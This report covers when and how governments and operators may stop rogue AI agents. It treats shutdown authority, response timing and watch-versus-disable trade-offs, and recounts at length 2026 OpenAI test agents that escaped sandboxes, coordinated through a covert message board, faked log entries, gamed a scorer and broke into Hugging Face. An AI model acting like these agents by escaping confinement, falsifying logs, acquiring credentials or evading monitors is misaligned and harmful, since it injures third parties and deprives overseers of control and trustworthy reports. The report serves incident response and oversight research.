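# Authorising force against autonomous systems: timing, monitoring and international sanction

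## What it means to use force against an autonomous system

An autonomous system is software or a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. The term covers AI agents, drones and uncrewed vessels. When such a system starts doing serious damage, its operator is the obvious person to stop it. If the operator will not or cannot, the job passes to a regulator, a court, the police or, in the extreme case, an army, all of which need legal authority before they act. National law determines who holds that authority within a country. If the system is in another country, international law also applies, and its central text is the UN Charter of 1945.

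*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical rogue agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and starts to demand payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent sends it falsified logs.

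The scenario takes place entirely in the United States. Suppose instead that the servers are in one country and the hospitals in another, and that the intrusions have begun to destroy patient records. Should the responders cut the agent off as soon as they notice it, or watch it first to learn where else it has got in? Who may order it stopped: the firm, the data-centre company, the government of the country where the servers are, or that of the country where the patients are at risk? Can whoever holds that power give permission before the damage becomes irreparable?

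### The terms

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida quoted in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, divides an AI agent into a model, which does the reasoning, and a "harness", a small program that calls the model and gives it memory. Disabling an agent means stopping it from acting, by any means from revoking its passwords to destroying its hardware. Cutting off its model may not be enough, because the harness can call another.

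Containment is a less demanding measure that cuts a system off from networks, accounts or other machines but may leave it running. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that a contained system may survive for a time, but insists that responders remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. Otherwise they will face the same threat again, possibly with dormant copies on other devices.

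Force here means coercive action against a system without its operator's agreement, including both court-ordered disconnections and missile strikes. International law applies its strictest rules to the narrower category of armed force, and lawyers disagree about when a purely digital operation counts as armed force.

The emergency itself is usually called loss of control, a term with no settled definition. Colgan and colleagues take theirs from RAND, the American research institute. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term when "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. This definition excludes ordinary breakdowns and deliberate criminal use, such as directing an AI to attack a hospital.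 In both cases, Colgan and colleagues note, there is an owner whom a government can order to act. The definition also excludes a drone with a narrow autopilot, however badly it strays.

Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Gruetzemacher follows, requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal appears to count a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions, found no consensus and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, perhaps very expensive, to contain. "Strict"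 loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. If the hospital agent spreads far enough, it probably counts as bounded loss of control.

These differences affect when a legal trigger would apply. The senators' wording would make emergency powers available whenever an agent exceeded its instructions, which happens often. The Safety Report's wording would make them available too late, because once regaining control is extremely costly, the chance to stop the system easily has gone. RAND's wording falls between the two but doesn't specify how much harm is enough, and Somani and colleagues themselves found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

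### Who acts, and on whose territory

"Stopping an AI" can describe three acts that have little in common legally.

An operator needs no one's permission to switch off its own system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did so in July 2026 when agents in one of its evaluations took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

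A state may compel someone on its own territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt AI, cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government's stated concern was a method of bypassing the models' safeguards; the models themselves were not out of control. The episode still shows how quickly a state can make a known company on its territory comply, even when, as here, it publishes neither the order nor its legal basis.

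A state may also act on another state's territory, by raid, missile or remote intrusion into a server. It then needs the other government's consent or a justification under international law, because that government is sovereign there.

Victims can also defend themselves without stopping the attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The hospitals in the example could likewise disconnect their own networks. That would keep the agent out but disrupt patients' care, and the agent could still attack somebody else.

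### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise and least costly to the bluntest.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm that deploys the system | The system hides its activity, or no human is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from networks, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
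| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre company | The company is unwilling, out of reach or itself compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from networks | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre company | Many private parties must all comply, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
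| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Less forceful measures quickly fail against the hospital agent. It evades monitoring by falsifying logs. Nobody can revoke all its credentials because nobody has a full list of them. The developer cannot shut the model down because the licence gave it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The data-centre company is therefore the first party able to act, but it sees a customer with a verified billing record.

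Rung 3 may achieve little even if the developer is willing. Nguyen argues in USA Today that a harness can switch from one company's model to another's, and to a foreign model if every American one refuses. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That holds for a small harness that has copied itself widely and can use a model from anywhere, but much less for an agent that depends on one specially adapted model on one set of rented machines. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told the same newspaper that stopping an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", by pulling a plug or blocking internet access. This is true for whoever controls the building, but Colgan and colleagues consider what happens when that party refuses or cannot be reached. For an outside authority, they rate cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best, for technical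 and legal reasons specific to the United States.

The ladder is a line of reasoning, and the evidence for its rungs is uneven. The first two have some support from testing, which has shown signs that agents may be able to evade monitoring and that some have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. For the last rung, the white paper cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The middle rungs are supported mostly by argument.

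Colgan and colleagues also warn against treating the failures as unrelated accidents. A developer may be unwilling to act or unable to, the system's own monitoring may be working against its owners, or officials may fail to agree in time that control has been lost. A capable agent could cause any of these failures by deceiving or pressuring the people involved, so several may happen together.

### Across a border

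Everyone in the table's third column is foreign to the country with the hospitals, but that country's government can still claim legal authority over the agent. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, sets out the territorial principle, under which a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct that has substantial effects on its soil. Destroying patient records would surely qualify. Whether the claim gives the government actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. According to Gruetzemacher, states acting against a system entrenched across borders either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty.

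Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which sets the basic rules on armed force, bars member states from threatening or using force against the territory or political independence of another state. The ban protects the host state, where the hardware is located, but not the agent. It has three accepted exceptions. First, the host state may consent. The Charter's text does not mention consent, but lawyers generally agree that valid consent removes the breach. Second, a state may defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs", though the conditions for doing so fit AI agents awkwardly. It must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Third, the Council may authorise action under Chapter VII if it first finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then call for measures short of armed force, including the interruption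 of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" (Article 41), which would seem to cover a data centre's internet links. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can turn to armed force (Article 42).

### The response-time condition

Each of these routes takes time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that faith in an off switch assumes that someone will identify the dangerous activity in time, find where it is running and be able to interrupt it. A plan must also say who can authorise the stop. Those requirements fit into one inequality:

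detection + tracing + decision + authorisation + execution < time available

Response time is measured from the system's first harmful act. Detection lasts until somebody notices. Tracing then establishes which system is acting, where it runs and who operates it. This can be slow because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are more possible sites and they are less visible. Next, someone has to decide that the system must be stopped and obtain the legal authority to stop it, which are the decision and authorisation steps. Execution includes checking that the stop worked. Eurasia Review illustrates the need for this check with a hypothetical military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges an order to stop while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through another service.

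The time to act runs out once the system does irreversible harm or spreads beyond reach. In a footnote, Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think some agents can already move that fast.

In a hypothetical timeline for the hospital case, detection takes 6 hours, tracing 12, the decision 2 and execution 1. Authorisation takes another 72 hours, because the government with the hospitals has to persuade the host state to act, and the host state has to get a court order. The total is 93 hours. If the agent copies itself to providers in other countries after 48 hours, the stop comes almost two days too late. Faster detection would not be enough, because authorisation alone takes longer than 48 hours. Cutting authorisation to 24 hours would reduce the total to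 45, just within the limit.

By the same arithmetic, authorisation decides the outcome only when the time available is between 21 and 93 hours. The other four steps take 21 hours in total. If an agent spreads in 10 hours, instant permission would change nothing, because the responders would still be tracing it. If it needs a week, even the slow procedure finishes in time. Writing S for the sum of the other four steps, A for authorisation and H for the time available, the condition is S < H ≤ S + A. Shortening A is worth the legal and political trouble only if dangerous systems tend to fall in that range.

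There is some reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, eight times the 12 hours assumed above. Perez also had two language models independently classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. About 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept showed no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity to stop for agentic systems and physical harms. Language models are not very reliable at classifying incidents from reports, and few of these incidents can have resembled the hospital case. Even so, the result is evidence that law is not always the bottleneck.

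Permission also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any rider was already permitted to press the button, so the delay was in deciding to do so.

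Companies are trying to remove the human steps from shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A company can set up such a procedure for machines it controls, which covers the lowest rungs of the ladder but not a hospital abroad.

Responders can also gain time by slowing the agent's spread. If the data-centre company blocked the agent's outgoing connections early and delayed its spread by two days, responders would have 96 hours instead of 48, enough to complete even the 93-hour procedure. But the company would need enough evidence to justify cutting off a paying customer, and the agent might notice the block and change its behaviour before anyone had found its other footholds.

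## Disable at once or watch first

Suppose the data-centre company has recognised the hospital agent for what it is and could cut it off immediately. Doing so would leave any copies and accounts the agent has elsewhere undiscovered, but watching it for a while to find them would let the break-ins continue.

The argument for cutting the agent off at once starts with those break-ins. While it is being watched, the agent can keep wiping records, and some of that damage is permanent. It may also be copying itself and gaining more footholds. The watchers can't be sure that what they see is true, either. The hospital agent sends its operator falsified logs, and OpenAI found, in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, that its own models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs. An agent that detects the surveillance may also hide, or do as much damage as it can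 before it is cut off.

One reason to watch first is that the alarm may be false, and switching off a system that hospitals rely on does harm of its own. If the alarm is real, a hasty shutdown removes only the part of the system that responders know about. It can also destroy evidence, because a computer that loses power loses the contents of its working memory, including any passwords and encryption keys in use. Shutting down the agent also ends any traffic between it and the people who run it, which is often a good clue to who they are.

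OpenAI made both errors in the summer of 2026. Its on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June, and a repair on 5 and 6 July left the agents another way onto the internet.

Only someone who can act now can choose between disabling a system at once and watching it first. In the 93-hour timeline for the hospital case, the government spends 72 hours waiting for the host state and its courts. It loses nothing by watching during those hours, and good evidence might shorten the wait. The data-centre company could shut the system down on the first day, so it is choosing to delay for every hour it watches.

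### Advice on human intruders

Computer-security teams have long faced the same question about human intruders. The 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls delaying containment "dangerous" because the intruder could gain further access or break into other systems. An organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised machine running may also be liable if the intruder uses it to attack somebody else. NIST approved of watching intruders only by redirecting them into a sandbox, an isolated environment that the defenders control, and even then it wanted the legal department to agree first.

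Cutting the connection isn't always safe either. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and, if disconnection makes the contact fail, overwrites or encrypts the whole hard drive. NIST therefore tells responders not to assume that a disconnected machine is out of danger. It also recommends taking a snapshot of a suspect system as early as possible, before anyone alters it by trying to repair it.

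NIST warns that identifying the attacking machine can be slow and futile, and that it distracts a team from limiting the damage to the business. That is sensible advice for a company under attack, but it is less suited to a government, which may need to know who operates an agent to have it switched off.

In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*. In it, NIST tells responders to balance quick recovery against "the need to observe the attacker" or to investigate more thoroughly. NIST says every strategy has trade-offs but doesn't say how to strike the balance.

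Other official advice gives more weight to the dangers of haste. Officials quoted in TechTarget warn that administrators who rush to limit the damage can alter short-lived data and alert the intruder, who may then hide the traces or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware. But watching an intruder takes skill, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's incident playbook, as SecurityWeek summarises it, links monitoring to advanced security teams with mature capabilities. A mid-sized firm that hasn't noticed its own agent breaking into hospitals is unlikely to have such a team.

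Armed forces call this trade-off intelligence gain/loss. Before destroying an enemy transmitter or server, planners compare the military benefit with the intelligence they would lose. The analogy is imperfect. An intact enemy transmitter can reveal plans that are useful in many other operations, while responders watching a rogue agent most need to learn how to stop all of it, and that knowledge is of little use if it comes too late.

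### Three months of watching Bredolab

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control through command servers. In 2010 LeaseWeb, a big Dutch hosting company, learned from the non-profit group Abuse.ch that a large botnet was probably running on its machines. The company usually blocked such servers immediately, but this time it called the police, according to *BREDOLAB*, by de Graaf, Shosha and Gladyshev. De Graaf worked for the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit, so the account comes from the investigators' side.

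The unit investigated from July to October. It tapped eleven servers, collected four terabytes of traffic and worked out what each machine did. One held the database of infected computers, another managed the malware, and others passed on commands. The operator revealed his identity by using one of these servers to visit his own Facebook and e-mail accounts. On 25 October the police took over the botnet's control panel and stopped it from distributing malware. They also sent the infected computers a program that displayed a warning, which users saw more than 300,000 times. Armenian police arrested the suspect at Yerevan airport, which Securelist dates to the next day, and he received a four-year sentence.

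Investigators believed that Bredolab could infect three million computers a month, according to ITPro's *Massive Bredolab botnet shut down*. At that rate, those months of monitoring allowed millions of new infections. The true figure may be far lower. The Internet Governance Project's *Dutch police inflates Bredolab botnet success by factor of ten* (2010) suggests that the police counted many machines repeatedly because they relied on internet addresses, which change. Using Microsoft data, it estimates about 3 million infections in all, rather than the 30 million that the police announced. If that estimate is right, the investigators overstated the botnet's size tenfold despite having about a month's access to its command servers.

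The shutdown did not last. The police and their partners had seized 143 command servers, but Martin (2010) noted in *Anti-botnet operations* that a couple of command nodes were still active afterwards. The Internet Governance Project adds that within days other criminals had set up new servers and regained contact with the infected computers, which nobody had cleaned.

The watching succeeded in finding and convicting the operator, but it largely failed to make the shutdown complete, and more of it would hardly have helped. The police knew that the infected machines existed but had no way to clean millions of computers belonging to other people, a job that the Internet Governance Project assigns to internet providers and their customers. Similarly, if an AI agent had copies in a dozen countries, a list of them would be useful only if somebody could disable them.

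### When watching pays: an illustration

A small model shows what the choice depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system.

Let u be the chance that unknown copies survive a shutdown. Watching lowers u at a rate k per hour; with k = 0.1, u loses about a tenth of its current value every hour. Let λ be the hourly chance that the system does grave, irreversible harm while it runs. Assume for now that any surviving copies will do such harm later. If u starts at u₀ and responders watch for t hours before shutting the system down, then

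chance of grave loss = 1 − e^(−λt) × (1 − u₀e^(−kt))

The factor e^(−λt) is the chance that nothing serious happens during the watch. The bracketed term is the chance that the shutdown then reaches every copy.

A little more watching raises the chance of a complete shutdown by k·u per hour. It also risks grave harm at the rate λ, but this matters only in the cases where a shutdown would have worked, which have probability 1 − u. In the others, the loss was coming anyway. So watching pays at first only if

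k·u > λ(1 − u)

and it should stop once u has fallen to λ/(λ + k), where the two sides are equal.

If u = 0.3, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 (a one per cent risk per hour), the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.007, so it is better to watch first. Watching should stop when u falls to 0.09, after about 12 hours. If λ is 0.05 instead, the right side is 0.035 and immediate shutdown is better.

| Hours of watching | Chance of grave loss if λ = 0.01 | Chance of grave loss if λ = 0.05 |
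|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 21% | 38% |
| 12 | 19% | 50% |
| 24 | 23% | 71% |
| 48 | 38% | 91% |

Even in the favourable column, most of the benefit of watching comes in the first six hours, and responders who watch for more than about 35 hours do worse than if they had disabled the system at once. The dividing line between the two policies is λ ≈ 0.043, or roughly a one in 23 chance of grave harm per hour. λ may well be below that while the hospital agent is only sending fake invoices, but it is surely higher once the agent has begun to destroy patient records.

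Two of the model's assumptions favour watching. The first is that every surviving copy leads to grave harm. If survivors did so only half the time, the best wait at λ = 0.01 would shrink from 12 hours to 5, and waiting would cut the chance of grave loss only from 15 to 13.5 per cent. The second is that u falls during the watch. If an agent makes copies faster than responders can find them, u rises and no amount of watching is worthwhile.

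### False alarms and unreliable observation

So far the alarm has been real. Suppose instead that it is false with probability q, that watching exposes a false alarm at a rate r per hour, and that a needless shutdown does a fraction c of the damage of a grave loss. The condition for watching becomes

k·u + r·c·q/(1 − q) > λ(1 − u)

The new term can reverse the answer. Without it, immediate shutdown was better at λ = 0.05. Suppose λ stays the same, nine in ten alarms are false, a false alarm takes two hours on average to expose (r = 0.5), and a needless shutdown is a hundredth as bad as a grave loss. The left side then rises from 0.03 to 0.075, above the right side's 0.035, and the best policy is to watch for about two and a half hours. This reduces expected damage by only about a tenth. If only half the alarms are false, the two sides are equal and waiting no longer has an advantage.

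False alarms therefore justify a short check, but not days of surveillance. How long the check should take depends on how quickly someone can tell a real alarm from a false one.

These results assume that the watchers find the copies that exist. For a real alarm with λ = 0.01, if watching reveals copies at half the assumed rate, the best wait is still about 12 hours, but the chance of grave loss falls only to 26 per cent instead of 19. If it reveals them at less than about a quarter of the assumed rate, responders should shut the system down immediately.

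Watching first helps less when some copies can't be found, however long the responders look. Suppose that half of the initial 30 per cent risk comes from such copies and that the responders don't know this. They watch for 12 hours and believe they have cut the risk to 19 per cent. The actual risk is about 29 per cent, barely better than with an immediate shutdown. If they had known about the hidden copies, they would have stopped watching after six or seven hours, with the risk at 28 per cent.

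Some evidence suggests that such blind spots exist. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them, so repeating it gained nothing on those 20. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, and spotting sabotage is a different task from finding hidden copies, so the share never caught, one half, doesn't carry over to the hospital case. But the result is evidence against assuming that u keeps shrinking for as long as someone is watching.

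Watching can also lead responders to dismiss a real alarm as false. The formula does not account for this risk, which should make everyone more reluctant to rely on what a suspect system reports about itself. Records that the system cannot access, such as a network carrier's traffic data, are better grounds for calling an alarm false.

### Between watching and disabling

Responders have ways to make watching safer, and ways to stop a system without losing what they would have learned from it.

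Throttling limits how many requests a system can send, how much data can leave the machine and how much computing power it gets. In the model, this lowers λ. If throttling brought λ down from 0.05 to 0.01, responders who would otherwise have had to shut the system down at once could watch for 12 hours and reduce the risk from 30 to 19 per cent. But a slowed system also gives them less to observe. If that halved k, the risk would fall only to 26 per cent. Throttling also affects only the machines responders know about, so any copies elsewhere would still run at full speed.

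Another course is to cut the network but preserve the memory and logs. The data-centre company can often suspend a rented virtual machine, which freezes every program on it and saves the working memory to disk. If the company does this before disconnecting the machine, a program like the one in NIST's example cannot react to the lost connection. With an AI agent, the model may run on a different company's servers from the harness, so investigators would want the memory of the harness's machine and the request logs from the model's servers.

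Preserved evidence considerably weakens the argument for watching. Investigators can search a frozen machine for credentials and addresses after the shutdown, so u may keep falling even though the known system has stopped. The only reason to delay is to learn what that search could not reveal, such as a message to a copy that the agent has not yet contacted. The remaining danger is that copies elsewhere notice the system has gone silent and act before investigators find them.

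Police took this kind of approach against Emotet, a botnet of about a million machines. SecurityWeek reports that the authorities seized its servers in January 2021, and Dutch police then sent the infected computers an update that quarantined the malware and set it to uninstall itself on 25 April. In the meantime, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the malware on more than 50,000 systems was connecting to police servers, which gathered evidence. So the harm stopped first, and the investigation continued for another three months. Unlike the Bredolab operation, this one also dealt with the infected machines. It worked because the malware accepted updates from the seized servers, and an AI agent may have no equivalent mechanism. Police also ran code on the computers of people who had never agreed to it.

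#### Pausing by default

After the intrusion, OpenAI introduced a procedure that favours pausing when in doubt. Automated monitors examine its models' actions and their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as the breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

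The rule allows a short check for false alarms and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. At λ = 0.05, half an hour of checking carries a 2.5 per cent risk of grave harm. If notification also takes its full 30 minutes, the risk doubles. NIST's older guide instead suggests by default that a caller who gets no answer wait perhaps 15 minutes, then try a manager, and continue up the hierarchy until someone responds. The suspect system may keep running during this time. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would terminate an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

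OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, the company was judging its own product and already knew the outcome of the case. A page also helps only if staff act on it. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert had a warning two weeks before the breach and decided that the evaluation need not stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false, which it was not. The change in the default may matter more than the better monitoring.

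A default pause suits OpenAI's evaluations because interrupting a test does little harm. For an agent that schedules operating theatres, c is much larger, and the hospital would need a manual procedure ready before it could adopt the same rule. This is a good reason to settle the matter beforehand. NIST observes that containment decisions are much easier with predetermined strategies, and suggests a separate one for each major type of incident, based on criteria such as potential damage, the need for evidence and the effect on services.

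### Which warning signs should trigger action

Any such rule needs a list of signs that trigger it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, names seven indicators, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The right-hand column below is an inference from the model above.

| Indicator | Meaning | Likely response |
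|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey | Stop: visible behaviour is no longer a guide |
| Manipulation | Exploiting users or operators, or working with other AI systems to get around human control | Stop, on the decision of people who haven't dealt with the system |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Pause and compare with independent records |
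| Self-preserving behaviour | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Stop: a later attempt may be harder |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond set limits | Contain at once: λ and u may both be rising |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | Pause if harm is possible, then investigate |
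| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment with human aims during use | Watch, and restore an earlier version if it continues |

The institute finds that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use. If any one of them justified emergency powers, governments would be using those powers constantly. Several are also hard to recognise. Scheming and goal misgeneralisation, for example, are explanations of behaviour, which a responder can't confirm in half an hour. The triggers that OpenAI is drafting are closer to things a monitor can record: attempts to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls.

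The institute also grades the overall situation from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Level 3 means several incidents in products in use with a consistent pattern. Level 4 means widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, or measurable harm. Ritika Verma, one of the framework's three authors, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can still be reversed. It can be at Level 3, but at Level 4 the ability to reverse it may be starting to break down.

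On that reading, Level 4 is too late to act. Yet Level 3 is a poor trigger for a single case, because it requires several incidents, and the hospital agent may be the first of its kind. The levels are more useful for deciding when a government should prepare, for instance by lining up the court orders and foreign contacts it would need. For an individual system, Verma's question about reversibility is more useful than the level number. That question corresponds to λ, the chance of irreversible harm.

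The threshold should also depend on the response it triggers. An operator risks little by pausing its own agent for an hour after one unexplained boundary breach, even if the pause turns out to be a mistake. A government would do far more damage by mistakenly cutting off a data centre or acting on another state's territory. Before doing either, it should have several independent signs, including evidence that the system is spreading or doing irreversible harm, and at least some of them should come from sources the system cannot alter. Collecting that evidence takes time, which is another reason for the operator to pause the agent first.

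## How long it took to detect and stop misbehaving AI agents in 2026

OpenAI had three warnings about its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, it could have switched them off without asking anyone, but they either kept running or were running again within days. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI's own technical report. Outside researchers later studied what the agents did, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from the study.

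### Three warnings

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which are supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with other agents. But the agents could download software from an internal package server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board.

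By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. That day, other agents created a repository on Hugging Face using passwords that account owners had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July breach. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

What the team did next is not public, but the message board stayed in use. Willison (2026) drew up a chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. It dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting. The new model could use the same server and read what earlier agents had left there. It later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

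Delay can allow training to reinforce misbehaviour, a harm missing from the usual argument about monitoring. An agent that misbehaves during training may be rewarded for it, and the next version will then do it more readily. OpenAI found that training had reinforced agents' habit of improvising ways to communicate with each other, which probably made them more likely to think of the message board later.

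On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to stop.

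OpenAI's report gives no reason for that advice. One possible explanation is that a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so a real escape can look like a good result. The agents kept installing their own tools on the server until 4 July, when they overloaded it and it went down.

That outage led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board.

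The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although one OpenAI team had seen it in May and responders had identified it again in June. They closed the hole they had found and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

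OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

### What the agents were doing

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

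Most of this began with tasks that probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent passes a task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

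The agents looked for a way to fool the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to fool, so they had no need to break into another company.

When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role on 21 July, it said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Its 26 August account kept that motive and added a second. OpenAI had access to its agents' written reasoning and was still revising its explanation five weeks later. A responder facing a live alarm therefore can't expect to know why an agent is misbehaving, and has to decide whether to stop it based on what it is doing.

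At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

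The agents' written reasoning was more reliable evidence. The agents made little effort to disguise it, and many described what they were doing as cheating or as outside their task. One wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI already used automated monitors to read such reasoning on many of its training runs, but it had not switched them on for these tests.

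The investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts are therefore less certain than they look, although their outline of events matches what OpenAI and Hugging Face report.

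### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted confidential data, including passwords, from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. They then went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The recovered actions run from the early hours of 9 July, when the agents were still moving through other parties' systems, to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour for over four days.

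Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a detection system that uses language models to sift security data for real threats. The disclosure doesn't give the hour of the alarm. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak, judging by the last recorded action. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". That wording suggests the weekend slowed the response, though Hugging Face does not say so. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends.

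Hugging Face responded without knowing whose agents had broken in. It closed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. When it told the public on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model was responsible.

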